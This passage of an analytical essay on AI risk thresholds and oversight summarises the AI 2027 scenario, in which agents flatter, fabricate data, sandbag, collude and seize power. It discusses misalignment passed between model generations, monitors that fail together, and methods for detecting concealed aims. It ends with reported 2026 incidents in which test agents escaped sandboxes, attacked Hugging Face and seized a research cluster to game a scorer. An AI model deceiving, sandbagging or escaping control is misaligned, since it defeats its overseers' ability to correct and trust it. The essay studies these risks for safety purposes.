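The margin must also allow time to build safeguards. If that takes two months after the alert, the company in the example needs a margin of 2^(5/4), or about 2.4, and should set its alert threshold at 42. If doubling times keep shrinking, as they do in the growth model when the return to research is above 1, any fixed schedule will eventually fail. Google DeepMind may test more often or move the alert if progress makes the margin too small, but it does not commit to a particular margin.

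Someone who believes in a single decisive threshold can object that a system might skip a level. If it went from below High to above Critical in one release, the safeguards for High models would never have been tried. Wider margins and more frequent tests reduce this danger. A company can test a model several times during training, which turns one large jump between releases into several smaller ones. It can also treat a model as having reached a level whenever it cannot rule that out.

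This reply works only if the tests come early enough. Google DeepMind requires a full assessment before a new model's first release outside the company, but its own staff may already have been using the model for some time. Another problem is that an eightfold margin would set off alerts for many models that are nowhere near dangerous, and people might start to ignore the alerts.

Astra did not skip a level, since OpenAI's first High model came about six months before the announcement that Astra might be Critical. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards with each release in between. This is some evidence for staged accounts, although it is a single case in a single area. However, there was little warning before the last step. OpenAI's published levels had nothing between High and Critical, and a possibly Critical model already existed by the time its tests indicated the risk.

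Even a wide safety margin is inadequate if the tests miss most of what a model can do. OpenAI treats each test result as a lower bound, because better tools and instructions may later bring out more ability from the same model. A model that deliberately underperformed would be a worse problem. If it scored 30 when its true level was 110, weekly testing would only add to the false reassurance. OpenAI plans to respond to deliberate underperformance by assuming the highest level of ability that the evidence allows, but someone must first notice the deception. OpenAI also expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models, so its ability to notice deception would then depend on whether those models were trustworthy.

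## Misalignment passed from one AI generation to the next

When a company uses AI models to guard against other AI models, a fault in one generation can weaken the checks on the next. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail how this could happen at OpenBrain, a fictional American company, with its models Agent-1 to Agent-5. OpenBrain wants each model to obey the Spec, a document that sets out the model's goals and rules. It also wants the models to speed up AI research to keep it ahead of its competitors.

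### Five agents

**Agent-1** is ready in late 2025. Its training rewards answers that human or AI raters like, which is not quite the same as rewarding honesty. It flatters researchers, and in a few staged demonstrations it hides evidence that it failed at a task. The safety team cannot tell whether it is firmly committed to honesty or is honest only where raters can check, because their tools for reading the model's internal workings are not good enough. The company continues because nothing very alarming happens in ordinary use and Agent-1 makes OpenBrain's algorithms improve 50 per cent faster.

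In January 2027, **Agent-2** triples the pace of OpenBrain's research. It has no new aims in the story, but the safety team finds that if it escaped, it might be able to copy itself to other servers and avoid detection. The tests don't show whether it would try. OpenBrain decides not to release the model and uses thousands of copies for its own research. After China steals the model in February, OpenBrain's leaders and the US government see any delay as helping a rival.

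In March, **Agent-3** writes code better than any human. It does some of its reasoning in an internal form that people cannot read, so they lose one way of seeing what it is doing. It covers up failures and uses statistical tricks to make dull results look exciting, and early in its training it invents data. Further training reduces the number of these incidents, so Agent-3 has become either more honest or better at lying. People need several days to check one day of its work, so Agent-2 helps to supervise it. Managers think their methods seem to work well enough and that anyone who disagrees should have to prove it.

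In September, Agent-4 achieves a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. OpenBrain could reward honesty only where it could check the answers, and it mostly rewarded success. Agent-4 therefore aims to succeed at tasks and advance AI, and it treats the Spec as a chief executive might treat annoying regulations. It doesn't try to escape, because OpenBrain will let it design Agent-5 as long as it appears aligned. Agent-4 intends to align Agent-5 with itself instead of the Spec.

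Agent-3 then notices that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 improves their performance on some safety research. Noise should make a model worse, so this suggests that Agent-4 has been underperforming on purpose. Tools that examine its internal activity also suggest that it thinks about deception and AI takeover when its work gives it no reason to. The safety team asks to go back to Agent-3, but the evidence is circumstantial and the Chinese company DeepCent is only two months behind. A committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. Quick fixes remove the warning signs but leave Agent-4's aims unchanged.

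In November, Agent-5's only aim is to make the world safe for Agent-4 by gathering power and removing threats. Its overseers see it as a brilliant adviser. Most of the monitoring falls to Agent-2, which is cheap to run but far less capable than Agent-5, and Agent-4 colludes with Agent-5. Agent-5 learns what evidence would reassure the committee and supplies it. Committee members also note that nothing bad has happened since their last vote. Senior officials come to depend on Agent-5's advice, so oversight weakens outside the company too. By the end of December, people have probably lost their last chance to control their own future.

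In the scenario's second ending, OpenBrain learns that Agent-4 is misaligned and shuts it down, according to AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026).

The models' aims worsen unevenly in this story. Agents 1 and 3 have much the same fault, dishonesty that earns a reward, and the large change comes when Agent-4 begins to act on its aims strategically. Oversight declines more steadily. People first lose the ability to read a model's reasoning, then the time to check its work, and finally control of the monitoring system, which Agent-5 largely designs. But visible misbehaviour falls after Agent-3's honesty training, so a scheme like the Institute for Security and Technology's, which depends on what people observe, could have shown an improvement in mid-2027.

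Kokotajlo and colleagues do not present the details as likely. Lifland, a co-author, says in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed, and that a specific hypothesis can be worth working through even if it is unlikely. The scenario's account of how the overseers behave is more useful, because it would apply to many other misaligned aims.

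### What the grades cover

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the forecasters at AI Futures Project reported that real progress had run at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace on quantities such as benchmark scores, revenue and computing power. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. On one coding benchmark, the best real score by the middle of 2025 was 74.5 per cent, below the scenario's 85 per cent. The forecasters later raised the overall figure to about 75 per cent.

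In the scenario, the rise from fully automated coding to superintelligence takes all of 2027, which began 21 months after publication and ends 33 months after it. At 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, these intervals become about 32 and 51 months, so the same events would run from late 2027 to the middle of 2029. At 75 per cent, they would run from about August 2027 to the end of 2028. According to the February grading, computing power was likely to grow more slowly in future, which would make these dates later.

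In November 2026, one measure, AI-driven acceleration, moved the other way. METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as in the past (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the speed-up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that, if METR was right, this acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario. METR's estimate covers a single company, and outsiders cannot check most of it. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, which then redacted the most important evidence, saying competitors could use it.

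Other data suggest slower progress. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam looks at the length of research tasks that AI completes with an 80 per cent success rate in real work at OpenAI. Between June and October, that length grew far more slowly than the scenario predicts. This finding and METR's estimate can both be true, because METR's estimate concerns well-specified tests and ordinary research is messier.

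None of this tests the scenario's account of misalignment. The 2025 predictions concerned only Agent-1, whose faults were mild and already familiar. One prediction was that no incident in ordinary use would be as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, and the forecasters acknowledged a possible counterexample, the "MechaHitler" episode involving xAI's chatbot Grok. They did not grade whether a model's honesty is deep or shallow. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* argues that nobody can grade a claim of alignment until something goes wrong. This is slightly overstated, since researchers can sometimes discover misalignment before it does damage. But a company with an aligned Agent-4 could report the same benchmark scores and revenue as a company with a misaligned one. If the scenario's capability forecasts come true on time, people should trust its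 dates more, but they will have little more reason to trust its account of misalignment.

The scenario put OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of its competitors, but when the forecasters graded that prediction, they found that the leading American companies were within about two months of each other. Real overseers may therefore face more pressure to carry on despite a warning than those in the story.

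### The misalignment cycle

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument about real companies. The paper comes from Apollo Research, as do the three degrees of loss of control. Handoff is the gradual delegation of AI research to AI agents that a company runs internally. Its three parts are doing the work, reviewing it and making the decisions. It is complete when AI agents build their successors without people directing, carrying out, reviewing or authorising anything.

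Companies cannot verify that their agents are aligned, so Pistillo and colleagues think there is a significant chance that a company will unknowingly give part of its research to a misaligned agent. The agent could then tamper with the data or rewards that shape the next model, or slow down the safety research that would have corrected it. It could also sabotage that model's tests, so the company would put a misaligned successor to work on the following generation. Pistillo and colleagues call this a misalignment cycle. Each new model is more capable, while human oversight weakens because AI filters what reviewers see, produces more than they can read, and takes on more abstract work that is harder to judge.

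The cycle requires only a misaligned agent with enough access and reviewers who miss what it does. It could happen without an intelligence explosion, even if the return to research in the growth model were well below 1 and each generation took longer to build than the last. Recursive self-improvement would make the problem worse, mainly by leaving people less time to notice it.

Inheritance can make later models much more likely to be misaligned. If each new model has a 5 per cent chance of becoming misaligned and inherits nothing from its predecessor, the tenth model's chance is also 5 per cent. But if a misaligned model always produces a misaligned successor, the tenth is aligned only if none of the ten became misaligned. The chance of that is 0.95^10, or about 60 per cent, which leaves about a 40 per cent chance that the tenth is misaligned. If people instead have an even chance of breaking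 the inheritance at each generation, the chance of misalignment levels off at about 9 per cent. The cycle is therefore dangerous when faults arise faster than people correct them, and moderately good correction greatly reduces the risk.

It is unknown whether misalignment passes on this reliably. Pistillo and colleagues note that misaligned agents have already tried to break into government websites and other companies, but that is evidence for the first step of the cycle, not for inheritance. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, state as a general rule that evidence for one step does not automatically support a whole pathway. An agent that wanted a successor with its own aims would also have to solve the alignment problem. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 has to do this from scratch, with 300,000 copies working at high speed, and Kokotajlo and colleagues concede that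 it might be difficult. Sabotage is easier, because an agent can leave its successor misaligned without being able to choose how.

### How much Anthropic has handed over

Anthropic has published the best-known measure of handoff, a scale from 0, where AI plays no part, to 5, where it is fully autonomous. At level 3, "AI collaborates", the AI does large pieces of the work under close direction. At level 4, "AI leads", it completes most of a task from a high-level request, while people supervise, correct its course and approve the result. Claude "led" less than 1 per cent of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26 per cent in August. More than 90 per cent of Anthropic's work is at level 3 or above.

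The figure has several limits. Anthropic produced it and used its own models to make the ratings. It measures how much work AI leads but not which work, and one choice about how to train the next model may matter more for control than a thousand routine experiments. Like the DeepMind scale of autonomy, it measures what people have handed over, not whether they could take it back. Where people approved the AI's work, they may have checked it carefully or only glanced at it.

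In their summary, Pistillo and colleagues infer that companies are increasingly handing over decisions about safety and deployment. The definition does not support this, because people still approve the results at level 4. In their more detailed account, they more cautiously describe decision-making as the least advanced part of handoff, with people still setting the broad direction and making the consequential decisions about whether to go ahead.

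People review very little of what AI agents do inside Anthropic and OpenAI. On Anthropic's most-used internal platform, automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and people read about 50 of these. Since the monitors flag one or two records in every thousand, Pistillo and colleagues estimate that there are 50 to 100 million records a week, which means people read roughly one in every one or two million. For OpenAI's internal coding agents, they estimate that people review between one record in 10,000 and one in 100,000.

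Such small shares do not by themselves show that oversight is weak, because 50 records a week might be enough if the monitors caught nearly everything serious and ranked it well. But the share that people read does not measure what the monitors miss, and Anthropic has acknowledged that it did not extensively evaluate the later steps, in which AI summarises the flagged records and people review them. Reviewers also have little spare capacity. At their usual rate, they would need about two years to clear 5,000 flags from an incident, though a company would presumably speed up in an emergency.

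### Four safeguards and one shared flaw

A company can respond that it does not depend on any single check. It might have four safeguards against a misaligned action: training that discourages it, tests before use, an AI monitor and a human reviewer. If each fails 10 per cent of the time, and the failures are independent, all four fail together with a probability of

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001, or once in 10,000.

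Now add a 2 per cent chance of a flaw that defeats all four at once. The probability becomes

0.02 + (0.98 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.0201, or about 2 per cent.

This is 200 times higher, and further safeguards barely reduce it if the flaw defeats them too.

| | Independent failures only | With a 2 per cent shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| A given safeguard fails | 10% | 11.8% |
| All four fail | 0.01% | 2.01% |
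| All five fail, if there is a fifth | 0.001% | 2.001% |

The first row shows why a company could overlook the problem. The shared flaw raises each safeguard's failure rate only from 10 to 11.8 per cent, so anyone who tested the safeguards separately would find four failure rates slightly higher than expected and might still multiply them together.

Shared flaws have several possible sources. Pistillo and colleagues note that AI monitors may have the same blind spots as the agents they watch, or may collude with them. Sienicki and Sienicki note that failures can also become correlated across society when essential institutions rely on the same models or infrastructure. Handoff makes such flaws more likely. If one model helps to write the training data, build the tests, run the monitor and summarise the results for the human reviewer, a single fault in that model affects all four safeguards.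 In *AI 2027*, all the safeguards remain in place after the committee's vote, but they come to depend on models that are deceiving their overseers.

A company can reduce the correlation by using a monitor from an earlier generation or another developer. An older model is less likely to share the newest model's faults, but it is also less able to understand the newest model's work, as Agent-3 found with Agent-4. Human reviewers are slow, but their mistakes are likely to differ from an AI's, so they can be valuable even if they do only a small share of the work. They lose much of this advantage if they read only summaries written by the model they are meant to check.

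### A system that hides its misalignment

The shared flaw that matters most for a staged account is a model's ability to conceal its aims. People value such an account partly because events at the lower levels warn them about the higher ones. A weak model that misbehaves is easy to catch, but one that is good enough at deception may pass every test and so look safest at the level where people most need a warning. This is a serious objection to any classification whose upper levels depend on observed misbehaviour.

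Evaluation awareness makes the objection a practical concern. Pistillo and colleagues report that models increasingly recognise when people are testing them and behave differently as a result. They also report that standard tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary models from ones that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned. The misaligned models may have recognised the tests, or the tests may simply have been poor, but either explanation makes a good result less reassuring.

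How much a pass reduces the chance that a model is misaligned depends on how often the test catches misaligned models. Suppose a developer believes a new model has a 20 per cent chance of being misaligned, and aligned models always pass. If the test catches 90 per cent of misaligned models, a pass reduces the chance to about 2.4 per cent. If misaligned models usually recognise the test, so that it catches only 5 per cent of them, a pass reduces the chance only to about 19 per cent. The developer sees a pass in both cases and may not know which case applies.

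A defender of stages can answer that concealment is a skill, and that models should be bad at it before they are good at it. Their early, clumsy deception would then serve as a warning. Agent-3's invented data fits this description. But the warning helps only if people don't mistake a drop in visible lies for progress, as OpenBrain did.

A better approach is to use evidence that doesn't depend on how a model behaves when it may know it is being watched. The two clues about Agent-4 were of this kind. Adding noise to a model can expose ability it is holding back, because the noise may disrupt its effort to underperform. Researchers can also use tools to look for signs of deception in the model's internal activity, whatever it says or does. Both methods are fallible. For example, an AI that does safety research has to think about deception for its work, and the tools could mistake this for a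 sign that it is deceiving someone.

Another approach is to test the overseers. Pistillo and colleagues propose that companies plant deliberate flaws, such as a hidden backdoor in code, among their agents' ordinary work and count how many get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. American airport security similarly tests screeners by projecting images of weapons onto their X-ray displays. The method would work even if the agents hid their aims perfectly, because it doesn't rely on questioning them. Apollo Research has run such tests on automated monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI, but Pistillo and colleagues know of no published test of the human reviewers behind them.

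Planted flaws can also reveal shared failures that separate tests miss. Suppose all four safeguards in the earlier example had a chance to catch each of 500 planted flaws. If their failures were independent, the company would miss an average of 0.05 flaws, so it would expect to miss none. With a 2 per cent chance of a shared failure each time, it would expect to miss about ten, and the difference would be obvious after a single round. But the test covers only flaws that people think of planting, and a very capable agent might find others. Reviewers and AI monitors may also be more alert when they suspect a test, so the results probably overstate how well they normally perform.

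The evidence from all these methods is only as trustworthy as whoever built the tools. In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 builds an internal-inspection tool that gives correct answers in every trial and then falsely reports that Agent-5's own thoughts are harmless. A company that wants an independent check therefore has to keep some inspection tools, and some people who understand them, outside the work it hands over to AI. This will seem wasteful as long as the AI's tools appear to be better.

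Detection does not stop anything by itself. In one case OpenAI disclosed, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but staff did not end the run until 2.5 hours later. OpenBrain's committee had more time and better evidence. Its members knew about the noise tests and the internal signs before they voted, but nobody had decided in advance how much evidence would justify stopping. With a rival two months behind, six of the ten members thought the evidence was not enough.

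## Gradual loss of human influence without a decisive event

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's committee holds a vote that people could later identify as the mistake. Other researchers think people could lose control of their future without any such moment. Companies, voters and governments would hand work to AI for sensible reasons, and each step would look harmless or beneficial. After some years, people would find they could no longer change direction. Some versions of this scenario end suddenly, and some do not require a misaligned AI system.

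### Measurable goals and influence-seeking systems

Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) begins by distinguishing goals that are easy to measure from goals that are not. For example, reducing reported crime is easier than reducing actual crime. Similarly, a campaign can persuade Bob to vote for Alice by trying many messages and keeping the ones that work. Helping Bob work out whether Alice would bring about the society he wants is harder, because no quick result shows whether the help worked.

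Machine learning will widen this gap because it works by trial and error. People will give AI systems measurable stand-ins for what they want, such as profit for value to customers, or fewer complaints for public safety. For a while, they will notice when a stand-in goes wrong and correct it. As the systems become more complex, people will no longer be able to make these corrections unaided, so they will hand that job to AI as well and judge its work by another stand-in. A police force might then reduce complaints by hiding its failures. Many people really will be getting richer, and informed observers will disagree about whether anything is wrong. Christiano calls this "going out with a whimper".

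The AI systems in the slow ending are misaligned because they use methods, such as manipulation, that people would not endorse if they understood them. But this ending does not require any system to seek power, whereas some systems seek power in Christiano's sudden ending.

Training keeps whatever behaviour scores well. A system that sought influence would score well, since doing a job well is a good way to gain responsibility. Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce such systems. He worries that many different aims could lead a system to seek influence, while few match what people intended. If developers favoured systems that seemed harmless, systems seeking influence would benefit from seeming harmless.

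These systems would have reason to behave well until people depended on automation too heavily to recover from its widespread failure. A war, natural disaster or cyberattack could then start a cascade in which some systems stopped cooperating and the disruption made others fail. Alternatively, nothing might visibly break, and military leaders might one day find that their automated forces ignored an order.

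Christiano remarks that if people are good at stopping small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one. This complicates any staged account, because success at the lower levels would remove the warnings that the middle levels are supposed to give.

### Accumulated harms and a trigger

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two routes to existential catastrophe. On the decisive route, a superintelligent system causes an abrupt disaster. The usual example is an AI that is told to make paperclips and turns everything, including people, into paperclips. On the accumulative route, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society's ability to recover, until a trigger causes an irreversible collapse. Many systems each damage a few parts of society, and the damage compounds where those parts depend on one another, so no single system has to reach every part.

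Her scenario is set in 2040. Fabricated videos and personalised propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible, and surveillance has destroyed trust in governments. Criminals use insecure household devices to attack infrastructure. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Financial markets crash, people who no longer trust any source of information resist efforts to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

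None of this requires a misaligned AI system, since people could cause all of it by misusing systems that do what they are told, with some help from ordinary errors. But the scenario does depend on a sudden event at the end. Kasirzadeh argues that a modest shock is enough once society is fragile, but simultaneous attacks on three continents are not modest. The scenario would support her argument only if it showed that a healthier society would have recovered from the same attacks.

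Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as the Covid-19 pandemic showed. The pandemic is good evidence that a local shock can quickly become global, but weaker evidence that people could not recover, since world output had passed its pre-pandemic level by the end of 2021.

### Institutions that no longer need people

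*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose influence without a triggering event or an AI system that seeks power. Economies, cultures and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people vote, go on strike and choose what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think a less visible reason matters more: these institutions cannot run without people. About 60 per cent of America's GDP pays for labour, and consumer spending is about 70 per cent. Governments need taxpayers, and also police officers and soldiers, who can refuse orders.

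AI could remove this dependence in five steps:

1. AI becomes cheaper or better than people at most work, including making decisions.
2. Companies and governments that keep people in these roles fall behind those that do not.
3. People earn a smaller share of income, so they have less to spend, pay less of the tax and gain less by striking.
4. Institutions have less reason to serve people. Where it already pays to harm them, AI does so more efficiently.
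5. Each institution that drifts away from people's interests pulls on the others. For example, companies use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion.

The second step can happen even if no existing company switches to being run mostly by AI. Suppose companies run mostly by AI produce 5 per cent of output and grow by 20 per cent a year, while the rest grow by 3 per cent. The AI-run companies will produce about 20 per cent of output after ten years, 53 per cent after twenty and 84 per cent after thirty.

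Remedies can make the problem worse. A government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, which would replace lost wages but leave people dependent on a government that no longer needed them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states funded by oil revenue, which tend to be less responsive to their citizens because they do not need their taxes.

Gradual loss of influence could lead to relative disempowerment, in which people live comfortably but have little influence, or absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to get necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues would call such an economy misaligned even if every AI system in it did exactly what its owner asked, because they apply the word to whole societies as well as to AI systems. The misalignment cycle, by contrast, begins with a misaligned agent.

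### Overseers who lose practice

People could slow any of these processes if they remained good at checking AI's work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that using AI makes people worse at checking it. The idea dates from 1983, when Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation". The more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when something goes wrong and they have to take over.

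Their paper argues for a position and reviews other people's studies. It reports no experiment of its own and rarely says how large the effects were. The studies also differ in how directly they bear on oversight:

| People studied | What researchers reported | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors performing colonoscopies at several centres | signs of lost skill after exposure to AI | the study was observational, so something else may have changed |
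| People writing essays with a chatbot | less connectivity between brain regions | the chatbot may simply have been doing part of the work |
| Experienced developers supervising coding agents | they trusted the agent's plan and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests | taking shortcuts does not show that skill has declined |
| Users of Claude, in real conversations | they rated conversations favourably even when their beliefs or actions were becoming less realistic | the users were seeking help and were not employed to check the AI |

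The colonoscopy study is the most relevant because it concerns a skill that doctors need to catch the AI's mistakes. As Mitchell and colleagues describe them, none of these studies followed people who supervise AI agents to see whether they got worse at supervising. The claim that "oversight degrades the overseer" is therefore plausible but not yet established.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. A tired reviewer approves a bad plan that an alert one would reject, as long as it reads well. If a company treats approvals as successes and trains its agents on them, the agents will learn to produce confident summaries and oversimplified plans, which make the next reviewer less careful. This can happen without anyone intending it. It is an example of Christiano's problem. Here, approval is the measurable stand-in for correct work.

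Companies could counter this by having reviewers record their own judgement before they see the agent's, or regularly do the work without AI. They could also watch for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same. Mitchell and colleagues admit that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the data against their staff.

### A threshold inside a gradual decline

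Even if the pressure on overseers grows smoothly, their ability to oversee may not decline smoothly. A simple equation illustrates how this could happen, though nobody has measured the quantities in it.

Let x be people's capacity for oversight, as a share of its maximum. Suppose it recovers at a rate of x(1 − x) a year through rest, practice and training, while a constant load h wears it down:

rate of change in x = x(1 − x) − h.

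Recovery is slow when x is near 1, because there is little left to regain, and when x is near 0, because few skilled people remain to train others. It reaches its maximum of 0.25 when x is 0.5, so a load greater than 0.25 always exceeds recovery.

With a smaller load, recovery and load balance at two values of x:

x = (1 ± √(1 − 4h)) ÷ 2.

Capacity settles at the higher value. If something pushes it below the lower value, it falls to zero.

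| Load h | Capacity settles at | Capacity collapses if pushed below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.16 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.21 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 0.24 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.26 | no stable level | collapses from any level |

When the load rises from 0.21 to 0.24, capacity falls only from 0.7 to 0.6. If the load then rises to 0.26, capacity eventually falls to zero. It would take about 16 years to fall from 0.6 to 0.4 and then about 6 more to reach zero. In the first year it would fall by less than 0.02, so people could easily mistake the collapse for a slow decline.

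Delay also makes the damage harder to reverse. People could reverse it by returning the load to 0.24, but only while capacity was above 0.4. If capacity had fallen to 0.3, they would have to cut the load below 0.21.

The same equation illustrates Kasirzadeh's idea of lost resilience. At a load of 0.09, a shock that reduces capacity by 0.3 lowers it from 0.9 to 0.6, and it then recovers. At a load of 0.24, the same shock lowers capacity from 0.6 to 0.3, and it never recovers. Small disturbances give some warning of this, because capacity recovers from them four times more slowly at a load of 0.24 than at 0.09.

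The threshold depends on the load staying the same as capacity falls. This is a reasonable assumption if agents keep producing work at the same pace however tired the reviewers are. But people might hand over less work when they see that they are checking it badly. If the load fell in proportion to capacity, so that it was h times x, capacity would settle at 1 − h. Raising h from 0.24 to 0.26 would then lower capacity from 0.76 to 0.74, without a collapse. So whether there is a threshold depends partly on whether people notice the decline and respond.

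### Whether people would adapt

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. consider only feedback that makes matters worse and describe societies drifting into disaster without meaningful opposition. Because people have often fought over new technologies, he expects AI to provoke organised movements and counter-movements that could divert or reverse the trend. He adds that the mere expectation of very powerful AI could cause a sudden upheaval, which he calls a social singularity, just as a rumour can cause a run on a sound bank. This upheaval would be a real threshold, but it would come from people's reactions and could arrive before AI reached any threshold of its own.

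His criticism is partly right. Kulveit and colleagues discuss opposition but expect it to fail, because companies will use their wealth to weaken it and countries that limit AI will fall behind those that do not. Christiano similarly expects popular movements for reform but thinks they would mostly be badly directed. These arguments explain why resistance would be difficult, but they do not show that the pressure to automate is stronger than it.

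*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) recounts how scientists warned in 1974 that chemicals used in refrigerators might be destroying the ozone layer. Governments agreed to phase them out 13 years later, in 1987, and it helped that manufacturers could develop substitutes. Norway has remained a democracy despite its oil wealth, which suggests that strong institutions can survive when a government relies less on taxes. But Norway's government still needs people to staff its offices, police and army, and AI could remove that dependence too.

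Chin also describes the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010. Automated trading had spread through American markets over several years. Then one very large sell order set off a chain of automated selling, and shares lost almost $1 trillion in value and rebounded in less than half an hour. An automatic five-second pause in futures trading helped stop the fall, and regulators later introduced similar pauses for individual shares. The institutions adapted only after a sudden failure, and they could adapt because the failure was recoverable.

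Mitchell and colleagues answer a narrower version of the objection, which is that people will learn when to trust agents as they did with search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent acts, so its user has to follow a plan as it unfolds. They also argue that agents are changing too quickly for people to adjust. The second reply is stronger. People do learn to supervise others who act for them, such as trainees, but agents are replaced every few months by more capable ones that make different mistakes.

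### Whether aligned AI would help

Aligned AI systems might warn people about the drift and help them reverse it. This is a strong objection to Christiano's slow ending, because an AI that really helped Bob decide how to vote could also help him see through misleading statistics. Christiano would probably agree, since he presents both endings as what happens if people fail to make AI systems try to do what people want.

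The objection is weaker against Kulveit and colleagues. They propose AI delegates that would represent people's interests and keep pace with the competition, but they deny that aligning individual systems is enough. An aligned AI that works for a company will help it automate. Even perfect advice might not change this. A fisherman who knows exactly when the fish will run out still has a reason to keep fishing if everyone else does. Aligned AI could help people negotiate limits and check that others keep to them, but those who were gaining from the loss of human influence would still have to agree, so it would help people more to notice the problem than to act together.

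Mitchell and colleagues argue that weak oversight could prevent the alignment that was supposed to make up for it. If the people who rate a model's answers during training are tired or too trusting, the training will reward answers that please them.

### Levels or several measures

Different parts of a society could reach relative and absolute disempowerment at different times, even though the two look like levels. In one country, AI might do most of the work while people still ran the courts and the police. In another, most people might have jobs while AI ran the police. Neither country is clearly more disempowered, and assigning each a single level would hide what it needs to fix.

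Kulveit and colleagues suggest separate measures for the economy, culture and politics. The economic measures include AI's share of GDP and the share of major company decisions that AI makes. For culture, they suggest the share of popular content that people create, and for politics, the complexity of laws, as a rough guide to whether people can still understand them. They also want to track how changes in one system affect the others. They leave open where the tipping points lie.

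Kasirzadeh proposes a network of bodies that would each monitor one sector and share their findings, as financial regulators do. She responds to the objection that accumulating harms are too complex to predict by acknowledging the complexity and arguing that monitoring can focus on critical thresholds. But she leaves the values of those thresholds to later work, so the bodies would not yet know when to issue a warning.

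Chin classifies risks by seven properties instead of levels, such as whether a risk is intentional and whether it arises from one agent or many. Gradual loss of control is unintentional, involves many agents and has non-linear causes. These properties describe the risk in more detail than a level would, but they do not show whether it is growing. Properties can also be as hard to assign as levels. For gradual loss of control, Chin lists the AI's competence and whether the harm is a direct effect as "variable" in the main discussion, but as "competent" and "first-order" in the summary table.

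Several measures tracked at once would describe these accounts better than ordered levels, but Christiano's warning about stand-ins applies to the measures too. If a law required people to make at least half of a company's major decisions, the company could comply by having employees click "approve" on whatever its AI recommended. Practical tests are harder to fake. Staff could be asked to do a week's work without AI, find planted errors, or reverse an AI's decision while being timed.

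A level is still useful for deciding in advance when people must act, if it leaves enough margin. In the illustration, if the load rose slowly, a rule that required action once capacity had halved would take effect only when the load had reached the tipping point. People could still recover by cutting the load immediately, but the longer they waited, the more they would have to cut.

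## The AI agent incidents of 2026 placed on the scales

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models, each disclosed that AI agents under test had acted against real people or organisations without permission. A fourth incident involved the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. To place an incident like these on a scale, an assessor needs to know which boundary the agents crossed, how long it took anyone to notice, who stopped them and what harm followed.

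### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards off. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer without internet access. The agents found ways to exchange messages and get online. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them used an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face. They ran code on dozens of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

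The attack was a form of cheating. Many of the agents had tasks that were accidentally impossible, and METR found that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most already had the right answer by illegitimate means but expected the scorer to check how they had got it. The scorer did not check, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

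OpenAI had several chances to prevent the Hugging Face breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The date Hugging Face cut off the agents comes from a blog post by Dubach.

| Date | What the agents did | What people did |
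|---|---|---|
| 12 May | left a first message for other agents | |
| 26 May | reached the internet | around this time, an OpenAI team saw messages and forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | took over a shared software store | staff investigated an alert and advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–7 July | overloaded the store until it failed | staff took it offline, closed the known gaps and resumed testing |
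| 8–13 July | set up a new message board and broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut off their access |
| 13–19 July | gained full control of an OpenAI research cluster | OpenAI noticed on 19 July and made the link to Hugging Face the next day |

Some people at OpenAI noticed within two weeks, but 68 days passed between the first message and the investigation that revealed what the agents were doing. OpenAI attributes part of the delay to poor communication, because the leaders who handled the July alert did not know about the message board or understand its importance.

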